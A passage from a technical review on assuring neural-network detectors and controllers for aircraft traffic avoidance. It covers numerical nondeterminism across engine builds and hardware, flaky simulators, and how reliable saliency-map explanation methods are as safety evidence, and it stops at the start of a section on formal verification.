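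| Network and board | 16-bit engines (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | 32-bit engines (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Same routines in every build |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, NX | 105, 105, 0 | 87, 85, 89 | 0, 0, 0 |
| ResNet-18, AGX | 243, 224, 183 | 151, 119, 95 | 0, 0, 0 |
| VGG-16, AGX | 269, 0, 269 | 223, 223, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Inception, AGX | 461, 296, 497 | 275, 161, 347 | 0, 0, 0 |

Rebuilding an engine therefore changed at most 0.8% of the labels, far fewer than retraining did on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The number of predictions, 60,000, equals the number of images in a set of deliberately corrupted photographs that Shafi and colleagues used. Corrupted images probably produce more near-ties between labels than clean ones, so rebuilding might change fewer labels on clean images.

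The cause is again that TensorRT times the candidate routines for each layer during the build and picks the fastest. In one build, the two fastest candidates for a layer took 0.0426 and 0.0427 units of time, so measurement noise could easily change which one was picked. When Shafi and colleagues saved the list of chosen routines and reused it, all the disagreements disappeared. Shipping one finished engine to every vehicle has the same effect, and the earlier study recommends it.

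Two open-source compilers, AutoTVM and AutoScheduler, each produced three engines with no disagreements among them. Shafi and colleagues attribute this to a check that compares each optimised step with the original and rejects it if the results differ by more than a set tolerance. A difference within the tolerance can still flip the result when two scores are nearly tied, so the agreement is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that a fourth engine will match. These compilers also lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, while TensorRT left it almost unchanged.

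Both studies compared labels only for classifiers. For detectors they measured speed, which also changed with each build. Three TensorRT engines of the detector RetinaNet averaged 9.1, 12.2 and 14.7 milliseconds per image on the same board. A developer who measures the worst-case delay on one engine therefore can't assume it holds for the next.

### Reduced precision

Using numbers with fewer bits makes a network faster and smaller, but it also changes the function the network computes. Shafi and colleagues report losing at most about 2% accuracy when they went from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. A developer should treat the converted network like a retrained one and test it directly.

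Precision also affects whether different computers produce the same output. Schlögl and colleagues ran one classifier on 14 CPU configurations. Grouping the configurations by identical output gave three groups at 16 bits, nine at 32 bits and four at 64 bits. Coarser rounding hides small differences, but any that remain are larger. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, compared with 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers.

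Computers add integers exactly, in any order, as long as the sum fits the format. Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which integer arithmetic eliminated all deviations. However, results can still differ because the program has to scale the sums back to 8 bits, and devices may round differently in this step. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021) describes integer results that differ under Android's interface for neural networks.

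### The cost of exact agreement

Bit-exact inference on a GPU requires software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix routines whose order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices. They switched off automatic tuning and avoided the specialised circuits that differ between GPU generations. All seven test multiplications then gave identical bits on three GPU types.

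Making a network's results repeatable can slow it down, by an amount that depends on the range of conditions covered. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for an earlier method that makes results independent of batch size on one type of GPU. Their own method also makes results match across GPU types, and runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as a previous method for doing so. That previous method is slow, so the comparison doesn't show the slowdown relative to ordinary software. These figures come from language models, which spend much of their time loading weights from memory, and the slowdown for a detector could be quite different.

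An auditor can also simulate the GPU without changing the original software. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add, then reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications bit for bit on a CPU. An investigator could use this approach to check a recorded calculation without the original GPU.

### From a score to a manoeuvre

Suppose the traffic detector reports every box with a score of at least 0.5. A distant aircraft scores 0.5000001 on the test computer and 0.4999999 on the onboard computer, so only the test computer reports it.

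How often such flips occur depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two computers whose scores differ by 0.0000002 would disagree on one candidate in five million. The detector processes about 1.2 million tiles an hour, so with one candidate per tile they would disagree about once every four hours. Most tiles show empty sky and should score close to 0, so the real rate is much lower. Rebuilding the engine is more likely to cause flips. For images on which two ResNet-18 engines disagreed, Shafi and colleagues found differences in class probability of 0.001 to 0.007, at least 5,000 times the difference in this example.

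The next step removes overlapping boxes, because a detector often proposes several for one aircraft. Conventional software keeps the box with the highest score, removes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Suppose box B overlaps both A and C by more than that amount, but A and C hardly overlap. If A scores 0.7000001, B 0.7000000 and C 0.6, the software keeps A, removes B and then keeps C, so it reports two aircraft. If rounding puts B slightly ahead of A, the software keeps B, removes A and C, and reports one aircraft.

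The tracker compensates for many of these changes. If it has already confirmed the track, it fills in a missing detection by extrapolation, and the pilot notices nothing. A missing detection matters more for a new track. If the tracker needs three detections in a row and misses the third, it starts counting again and confirms the track three pictures later than it otherwise would, a delay of half a second at six pictures a second. The system sends out tracks only once a second, so the alert may arrive a second late.

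The effect on the flight path depends on the controller. A controller that turns the aircraft in proportion to the threat's position starts the same turn slightly later and corrects it with each new image. If the controller must instead select either a climb or a descent, it may select differently when the two options are nearly equal. The aircraft then follows a different path, and the camera records different images from then on.

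A simple model describes the two cases. Let d₀ be the initial difference between two flights and a the factor by which it changes at each step. After n steps the difference is

dₙ = aⁿ × d₀

With a = 0.9, only 12% of the difference remains after 20 steps. With a = 1.1, the difference is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps and ten million times as large after about 170 steps, which take less than half a minute at six pictures a second. Real control loops are more complicated, but a stable one damps small differences as long as no threshold lies nearby. Designers can use two thresholds, for example 0.5 to open a track and 0.3 to continue it, so that a score hovering around 0.5 doesn't switch the track on and off.

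### Small changes in the scene

Bit-exact inference guarantees only that the same image produces the same output. A moving camera almost never records the same image twice, and a tiny change in the scene can still greatly change the output of a bit-exact network.

Azulay and Weiss (2019), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving or rescaling an image slightly can drastically change a classifier's answer, partly because many networks discard values between layers to save computation. For example, if a layer outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps every second value, it keeps 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one position, the network keeps 1, 1, 1 instead. Smoothing the values before discarding any and training on shifted images both reduce the problem, but Azulay and Weiss found that neither eliminates it.

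Later designs handle pure shifts more thoroughly. *Truly Shift-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2021) describes classifiers that select which values to keep based on the image's content. These classifiers gave the same answer for every whole-pixel shift in which pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) extended this to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. These guarantees cover only part of what happens in flight, because a real camera brings new pixels into view and an approaching aircraft also grows, turns and changes brightness.

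Manfredi and Wang (2020) found the same weakness in object detectors. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, they shifted test images slightly and searched for the shifts that gave the highest and lowest average precision. Several common detector designs were sensitive to a shift of even one pixel, and none of the remedies tested removed the effect.

Natural changes between video frames can also reduce a network's accuracy. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021) built two collections containing 3,139 groups of video frames that human reviewers considered similar. They counted a classifier as correct only if it labelled every frame in a group correctly. Median accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than on single frames in one collection and 10 points lower in the other. For three detectors, average precision fell by a median of 14 points,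 because the detectors changed both the labels and the positions of boxes.

This measure is strict because one bad frame makes the whole group count as a failure, even though a tracker might compensate for that frame. But it reveals unstable detections that an average over single images would hide. The consequences of a changed label depend on the tracker. If the tracker discards an object's history each time the label changes, as the software did in a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, repeated changes can prevent the system from predicting the object's path.

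A developer can tell the two kinds of instability apart by replaying recorded video. If the same frame gives different outputs on repeated runs, the computer configuration is the cause. If each frame repeats exactly but neighbouring frames disagree, the network is sensitive to the scene, and changing the library or processor won't fix that.

### Simulations that do not repeat

Developers test controllers largely in simulation, but a simulator can produce different results each time it runs the same scenario. Many driving simulators use game engines, which are designed for speed rather than exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022), in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated identical scenarios in the open-source simulator CARLA and compared the vehicles' paths. The paths differed between runs, especially when the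 computer was heavily loaded or after a collision. In other configurations the variation was small enough to ignore. Chance and colleagues recommend measuring the variation for each set-up before relying on the results.

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the software. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) found that flaky tests were common across two simulators and five test set-ups. The flakiness also affected automated searches for dangerous scenarios, because a search may follow a result that does not recur. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 85%, 82% and 96% in three set-ups. Such a classifier can help decide which tests to repeat, but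 it still misses some flaky ones.

A single pass is weak evidence in a flaky simulation. If a controller collides in 20% of repetitions of a scenario, it has an 80% chance of passing one run and about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing ten in a row. A test report should therefore give the number of runs and the spread of results. The spread in the simulator may differ from the spread on a real road, so a developer has to measure the two separately.

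### What a fixed configuration secures

A manufacturer can remove most numerical variation by freezing the whole installation along with the weights. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service for repeatable language-model inference that fixes the GPU type, driver, library versions and order of additions. For a detector, the manufacturer would also fix the batch size and ship one finished engine.

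Tests on this installation then apply to every identical copy, apart from hardware faults. An investigator can replay a recorded image and get the same boxes, provided the recording includes every input. Some inputs are easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's standard prompt included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, outputs diverged on up to 37.6% of prompts, and the divergence looked like a hardware effect.

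Keeping the configuration fixed is harder with commercial GPUs. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, describes vendors that correct drivers without announcing it and keep the chips' internal control programs secret. New designs appear about every 18 months, while an aircraft may stay in service for decades. GPUs also change their speed with temperature and supply voltage, and two chips sold as the same product may route data differently, so identical outputs can arrive at different times. Flaherty reports that developers are currently advised to use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the developer configures, because they are easier to document.

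A network in a fixed configuration repeats its mistakes, and small camera movements may still make detections appear and disappear. Mathematical proofs about the network need separate attention because they typically assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs in floating point. Murray (2026) examines this gap in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

When a processor goes out of production, the manufacturer can run the stored test images on the old and new hardware and inspect every box that appears, disappears or moves. Small differences in scores may be acceptable if the boxes, tracks and timing stay within their limits. The comparison covers only the stored images, so the manufacturer should include many whose scores lie close to the threshold.

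## Tests of methods that explain detectors and controllers

Explanation methods can show which parts of an image a detector's output depends on, and engineers have used them to find real faults. In experiments, however, some popular methods gave almost the same picture for a trained network as for one with random weights. Equally accurate networks also produced different explanations, and people who were given explanations often missed faults.

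### Heat maps from gradients

Most explanation methods for images produce a heat map. The simplest kind, a gradient heat map, reuses the backward pass from training. It keeps the weights fixed and works out how a score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

importance of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the score, for example the detector's confidence that a box contains a fixed-wing aircraft, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

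The gradient covers only tiny changes. If an aircraft already scores 0.999, changing one pixel slightly may have almost no effect, so even the pixels on the aircraft can seem unimportant. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, starts from a baseline image, often plain black, and fades in the real image step by step. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each average by the pixel's total change. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write it as

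IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the image, x′ the baseline and f the network's output. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by discarding negative gradients at ReLUs, which are units in many networks that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The resulting pictures are sharp and easy to look at.

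Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works with the network's internal feature maps. A feature map is a small grid of numbers that record how strongly some pattern occurs in each part of the image. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient of the score over each one, which gives one weight per map:

aₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

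where Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to wings and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to cloud edges and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell where the maps have the values 4 and 5, the result is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. In a cell with the same cloud edge but no wing, the result is −1, which is set to 0. The grid is coarse, and if each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, a distant aircraft may fit inside one cell.

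Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers, but a detector's image may contain several aircraft. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to the detector YOLOv3 in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* and found that it highlighted all objects of similar categories instead of only the one in the chosen box.

### Hiding parts of the image

Their own method, D-RISE, needs no access to the weights or gradients. It hides random parts of the image and records whether the detector still finds the object. The idea comes from a method for classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). D-RISE explains one box as follows:

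1. The software generates random masks, typically 5,000. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell stays visible with probability 0.5. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which blurs the edges of the cells, and shifts it by a random amount.
2. It applies each mask to the image, so that the hidden parts turn black.
3. The detector processes every masked image and proposes boxes.
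4. For each mask, the software finds the proposed box that is most similar to the original one and uses the similarity as the mask's weight.
5. It adds up all the masks, each multiplied by its weight.

Areas that were visible whenever the box survived end up with high values. The similarity is a product:

similarity = overlap × class similarity × objectness

Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity compares the two sets of class probabilities, and objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the similarity is their product, 0.36. One low factor makes the product low, so a mask gets little weight if the detector still produces a box but puts it in the wrong place or gives it the wrong label.

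D-RISE can also explain a missed object, because an engineer can draw a box around it by hand. In one picture the detector had missed a backpack, yet the saliency map highlighted its straps. The network had apparently picked up useful features but lost the object at a later stage. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned those features.

The method took Petsiuk and colleagues about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, another common detector, on a fast graphics processor. That is acceptable after a test flight but too slow for a pilot to use in the air.

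Random masks also introduce sampling error. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that the reasoning behind RISE holds for an unlimited number of masks, and that in practice the method only estimates each pixel's importance. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.2. A given cell is visible in about 2,500 masks and hidden in the other 2,500, so the difference between the two average weights has a standard error of

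0.2 × √(1/2500 + 1/2500) ≈ 0.006

A part of the image that changes the average weight by less than about 0.01 may appear in one map but not in the next. Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable but does not remove the error.

### Randomising the network

A heat map that stays the same when the network changes cannot explain the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

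Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, barely changed when the weights became random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without training. Such a map could trace an aircraft neatly regardless of what the network had learned.

Integrated gradients was harder to judge because the signs of its values no longer matched the original map after randomisation, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. The formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the object's shape stays visible even if the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

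*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes these tests and argues that their results depend on the images used. It combined two objects in each image and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore pass on another, so a developer has to repeat the test on their own network and images.

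Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested whether the saliency maps for three detectors changed when the detectors' weights were randomised. They inspected the maps for 15 images and scored each combination of detector and method out of 7 for how clearly the maps changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1.

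The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation discards nothing and works like a plain gradient, which explains why it did so well on that detector. On Faster R-CNN, the randomised network produced a checkerboard pattern that inflated a numerical measure of similarity. The scores are based on visual judgement of very few images, and they show only whether a map changes with the weights, not whether it highlights the right pixels.

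### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves some mathematical limits of attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others.

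Suppose a detector's score depends on the brightness of the background, rising from 0.2 for black to 0.8 for medium grey and then staying flat up to white. If the background is light grey and the baseline is black, brightness gets an attribution of 0.6, yet making the background slightly lighter or darker has no effect. Now suppose the score instead rises and then falls back to 0.2 at the current brightness. The attribution is zero, although a small change in brightness would change the score.

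The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, which a black image normally does. The network type must also be flexible enough to represent any behaviour of interest near the image together with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, some network then has both. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether the network depends on the feature, and every decision rule based on it satisfies

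specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case rate at which the rule flags networks that depend on the feature, and specificity is the worst-case rate at which it passes networks that don't. A rule with 90% sensitivity may have a specificity of no more than 10%, which is no better than guessing.

This is a worst case over every function the network type could represent, and training produces only some of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks per dataset with different seeds and tested whether attributions revealed which features the output was sensitive to. On images, SHAP, integrated gradients and even plain gradients did about as well as guessing. However, each feature was a single pixel, and an engineer usually wants to know about something larger, such as a wing or a patch of snow.

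*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a more pessimistic result for simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make a standard attribution fail. It proposes attributions for groups of features as a remedy. Grad-CAM and D-RISE values don't have to add up to a difference in scores, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not directly apply to them.

Plain gradients reliably show whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the network again. To test whether an aircraft detector depends on snow, an engineer can replace the snow in a few hundred pictures and count the detections that disappear.

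### Benchmarks for detector explanations

Removing the highlighted part of an image is also a simple check on a heat map. *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (Leventi-Peetz and Östreich, 2022) applied Grad-CAM to a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten. The maps for "toy poodle" and "Persian cat" both highlighted an area near some paws. When the paws were cut out, the poodle's probability fell from 8.0% to 1.8%, as expected from the map, but the cat's rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, although the map had marked the paws as evidence for the cat. The cat may have gained only because other labels lost, since the probabilities of all classes add up to 100%, and one photograph is too little evidence to tell whether the maps are reliable.

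Benchmarks repeat this check on thousands of objects. The deletion score measures how quickly the detection disappears as pixels are removed, starting with the most important. The insertion score measures how quickly the detection appears as pixels are added to an empty image in the same order. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value lies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues measured all three for YOLOv3 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

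| Method | Hottest point in the box | Hottest point within the object's outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE scores best in every column, but its lead over the plain gradient in the deletion score is tiny. The deletion and insertion scores also use the same similarity formula as D-RISE, which may favour it. All these tests give the detector images with missing parts, which were not in its training data, so a detection may vanish because the image is unusual.

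The pointing game has a different weakness in that it can penalise a faithful map. D-RISE maps showed that the detector used the tap to find a sink, although the tap lay outside the labelled box. A faithful map has to highlight the tap, and the pointing game would count that as a miss. Judging maps by human expectations can also mislead. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of detector explanations, lists the greater consistency of RISE's smooth maps with human explanations as an advantage, but a map can match what people expect and still misrepresent the network.

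Newer methods aim to be faster and to separate neighbouring objects. *ODAM* (2023) uses gradients to make a heat map for each detected object, and most of the heat falls inside the object. A training procedure meant to separate the maps further made the faithfulness scores slightly worse. *EIVE* (2026) develops maps of individual objects for detection transformers such as DETR. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues that found common faithfulness scores to be statistically unreliable, so a certifier should be wary of small differences between methods.

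### Explanations from different seeds

Networks trained with different seeds make different mistakes, and they can also have different explanations for the answers they share. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained the same classifiers repeatedly, changing only the seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate, which sets how many units training randomly switches off. They computed SHAP values or integrated gradients for each network. A simple classifier then tried to guess from an explanation which of two networks it came from. If M is the share of correct guesses, the consistency of the explanations is

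C = 1 − average of 2 × |M − 0.5|

Guessing at random gives M = 0.5 and a consistency of 100%. Perfect guessing gives 0%.

Consistency was only 7% for a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. For a larger network that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, it was 33% with SHAP and 17% with integrated gradients. A consistency of 33% means that the simple classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time. The maps differed on the heart and lungs and in the background of the X-rays. Having three X-ray networks vote raised consistency only to 34%.

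Support vector machines, an older type of model, reached 94% on the digits. Like the linear models that Summers and Dinneen trained, they have a training problem with a single best solution, so different seeds lead to nearly the same model.

The measure is strict because it can count differences that an engineer would not see. If one network's values were always 1% higher than another's, a classifier might tell their maps apart perfectly. Low consistency therefore shows that the two networks' explanations differ systematically, but an engineer might still draw the same conclusion from both.

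Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the networks rather than the explanation methods, because standard measures of explanation quality were only weakly related to consistency. This is plausible, since a faithful method has to give different explanations for two networks that use different parts of the image. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this into a theorem about ranking features by importance. If two features are so closely correlated that equally good models can rely on either one, a ranking that follows each model will reverse their order between models, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong for at least one model. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two features unranked. A proof checker has verified the logic, but a developer still has to find out whether a given detector has such features.

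The effect also appears in newer network designs such as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines whether decoding these patches yields a meaningful map. In one configuration, training with three different seeds on data from the same distribution led to three outcomes, which the paper labels aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability.

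The explanation method can add variation of its own. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this variation from the model's, for models that use tabular data, by changing either the model's seed or the explainer's seed. The model's seed generally caused more variation on two small datasets, and the explainer's seed caused more on two larger ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which different explanation methods disagreed about the same model and practitioners had no reliable way to choose between them.

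Hardware is a minor concern by comparison. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich ran their fixed networks on five computers and obtained the same Grad-CAM explanations on all of them, although some class probabilities differed after the fourth decimal place.

An explanation therefore applies only to the set of weights it was made for. If a manufacturer retrains the traffic detector, heat maps of the old network are not evidence about the new one, even if both detect the same aircraft. A changed heat map does not prove that the new network has a fault, because maps from two networks trained the same way from different random seeds could differ as much.

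### Explaining learned controllers

Heat maps for controllers show which parts of the input influence the chosen action. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues (2018) blurred one small area of a video game screen at a time and measured how much the controller's action probabilities changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the maps highlighted the area around a tunnel through the wall. This suggested that the controller had learned to aim for tunnels.

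Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested such interpretations in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. If the controller recognises tunnels, the map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. When the researchers moved the pattern of bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow. In another game, Amidar, the maps emphasised the score display. Changing the displayed score affected how the controller played, but the effect was only weakly related to how strongly the map highlighted the score. The researchers conclude that these maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment.

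Another approach replaces the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) describe a method called VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. The network first controls a simulator while the software records each situation and the action taken. The software fits a tree to these records and lets the tree take control. The tree makes mistakes and gets into situations the network never met, so the software asks the network what it would do there, adds the answers to the records and fits a new tree. This repeats many times. Situations count for more if a wrong action would be costly:

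weight = expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the worst action

The decision trees earned as much reward as the networks in a version of Pong, in a simpler toy game and in balancing a pole on a cart. The trees used a handful of measurements, such as positions and speeds, rather than pixels. Tracks from the traffic detector would suit this format, and a rule such as "if the time to collision is below 25 seconds and the other aircraft is above, descend" is easy to review.

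A tree with hundreds of branches is much harder to review than a small one, and it won't match the network in every situation. If the network controls the aircraft and the tree only explains it, a reviewer may approve a rule that the network does not follow. Installing the tree in place of the network avoids this problem but does not remove errors in the tracks the tree receives.

### Finding faults with explanations

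Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a fault in a detector and checking whether the method reveals it. Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in the training images. The trained detector then mistook background for a hydrant when a dot was nearby, and the explanation method D-RISE highlighted the dot. But the experimenters knew what to look for. Tests on normal images would also have suggested a problem, because average precision for hydrants fell by 11%.

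Explanation methods are less helpful when users don't already know the fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested heat maps, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training images on networks confirmed to rely on planted cues. None of the methods was effective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also suggested faults in networks that had none. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020, by some of the same researchers), participants failed to identify defective classifiers from heat maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels.

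*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews the largest set of user studies, which comes from a programme that the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2017 to 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong, which is encouraging for safety.

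One study from the programme, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), tested how well 124 people understood a controller in a strategy game. Some saw heat maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the controller expected from each action, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group with both understood the controller significantly better than the group with neither.

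Many evaluations of detector explanations measure only which map people prefer. Petsiuk and colleagues showed 32 people maps from an accurate detector and a weaker one for objects that both had found. People preferred the accurate detector's map in 50% of responses and the weaker detector's in 27%. In *ODAM*, 40 people ranked maps from four methods by how reasonable an insight each map gave. These studies provide little evidence about whether an engineer would find an unknown fault using the maps.

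### Concepts and internal units

Concept-based methods search a network's internal values for things a person can name, such as snow or a propeller. To label the internal units systematically, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images to which each unit responds most strongly. They then use a second network, trained on pictures and text, to place the unit on a searchable map of meanings. An engineer can type "watermark" and get a list of the units that respond to watermarks. The method identified units tied to irrelevant features and let the researchers compare a network for diagnosing skin cancer with the rules doctors use.

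The labels depend on the second network, which can be wrong. A unit that responds to snow may also have little influence on the output, so an engineer still has to change the input or switch off the unit to measure that influence. The search works best for concepts the engineer thinks of, a difficulty that the 2022 experiments exposed.

The best-known case of explanations revealing a fault that testing had missed comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted a classifier's heat maps into groups and found that the classifier recognised many horses by a photographer's watermark. The test photographs carried the same watermark, so test accuracy did not reveal the fault. There seems to be no published case yet in which internal analysis of a driving or flying network predicted a dangerous error that its test campaign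 had missed and a new test then confirmed.

### The dispute over explanation as safety evidence

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use models people can read directly. She reasons that an explanation that agreed with the network on every input would be equivalent to the network, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, particularly when the data has meaningful features. VIPER's results support her view for controllers with a few measured inputs.

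Perception is harder, because nobody has written a short set of rules that finds aircraft in raw pixels. Rudin points to networks that justify a label by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, showed that the similarity such a network computes can differ from the similarity a person sees. Two patches may look alike to a reviewer but be far apart in the network's internal values. A manufacturer could still limit the unreadable part to the detector and keep the tracker and avoidance logic readable.

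The failed randomisation tests and user studies support Durand and colleagues, who would use explanations for debugging but not for approval. Cima and colleagues set out to identify which gaps in the assurance process, "if any", explanations could fill.

Some explanations come with a proof. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that look for a small set of input features that, if unchanged, guarantee the same decision under any allowed change to the others. For an aircraft detector, such a proof might show that no allowed change to the clouds would remove the detection as long as the pixels on the aircraft stay the same. A certifier could use this as evidence, but it covers only one image and takes a lot of computation for large networks.

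Others hold that sufficient testing makes explanations unnecessary. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that thorough validation is a more direct way to show that a medical system is safe. Similarly, doctors use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that they work.

It is hard to know when testing is sufficient. A test set from the same source as the training data can share its flaws, as the horse photographs did. Watson and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that used metal markers on X-rays to recognise the hospital, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did reasonably well on data from those hospitals but failed to generalise to others. A test at a new hospital reveals this fault without any explanation of the classifier, but someone first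 has to suspect that the hospital matters.

If D-RISE heat maps of distant aircraft often highlight condensation trails, the developer may suspect that the detector relies on the trails. To test this, the developer can collect pictures of aircraft without trails and count how many the detector misses.

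## Proofs and failure statistics

A certifier might accept a network that nobody can explain if someone could establish where and how often it fails. A proof can rule out a failure for every input in a defined set. Verification tools can now prove useful properties of small controllers, but proofs about camera images cover only a tiny part of the inputs a detector processes in service. Testing can estimate a failure rate if the test conditions resemble those in operation. It can support a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000, but it falls far short of one in a billion.

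### Bounding a network's output

Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a verification problem as a pair of conditions. The precondition defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition defines the acceptable outputs. The property holds if

for every x that satisfies the precondition, f(x) satisfies the postcondition

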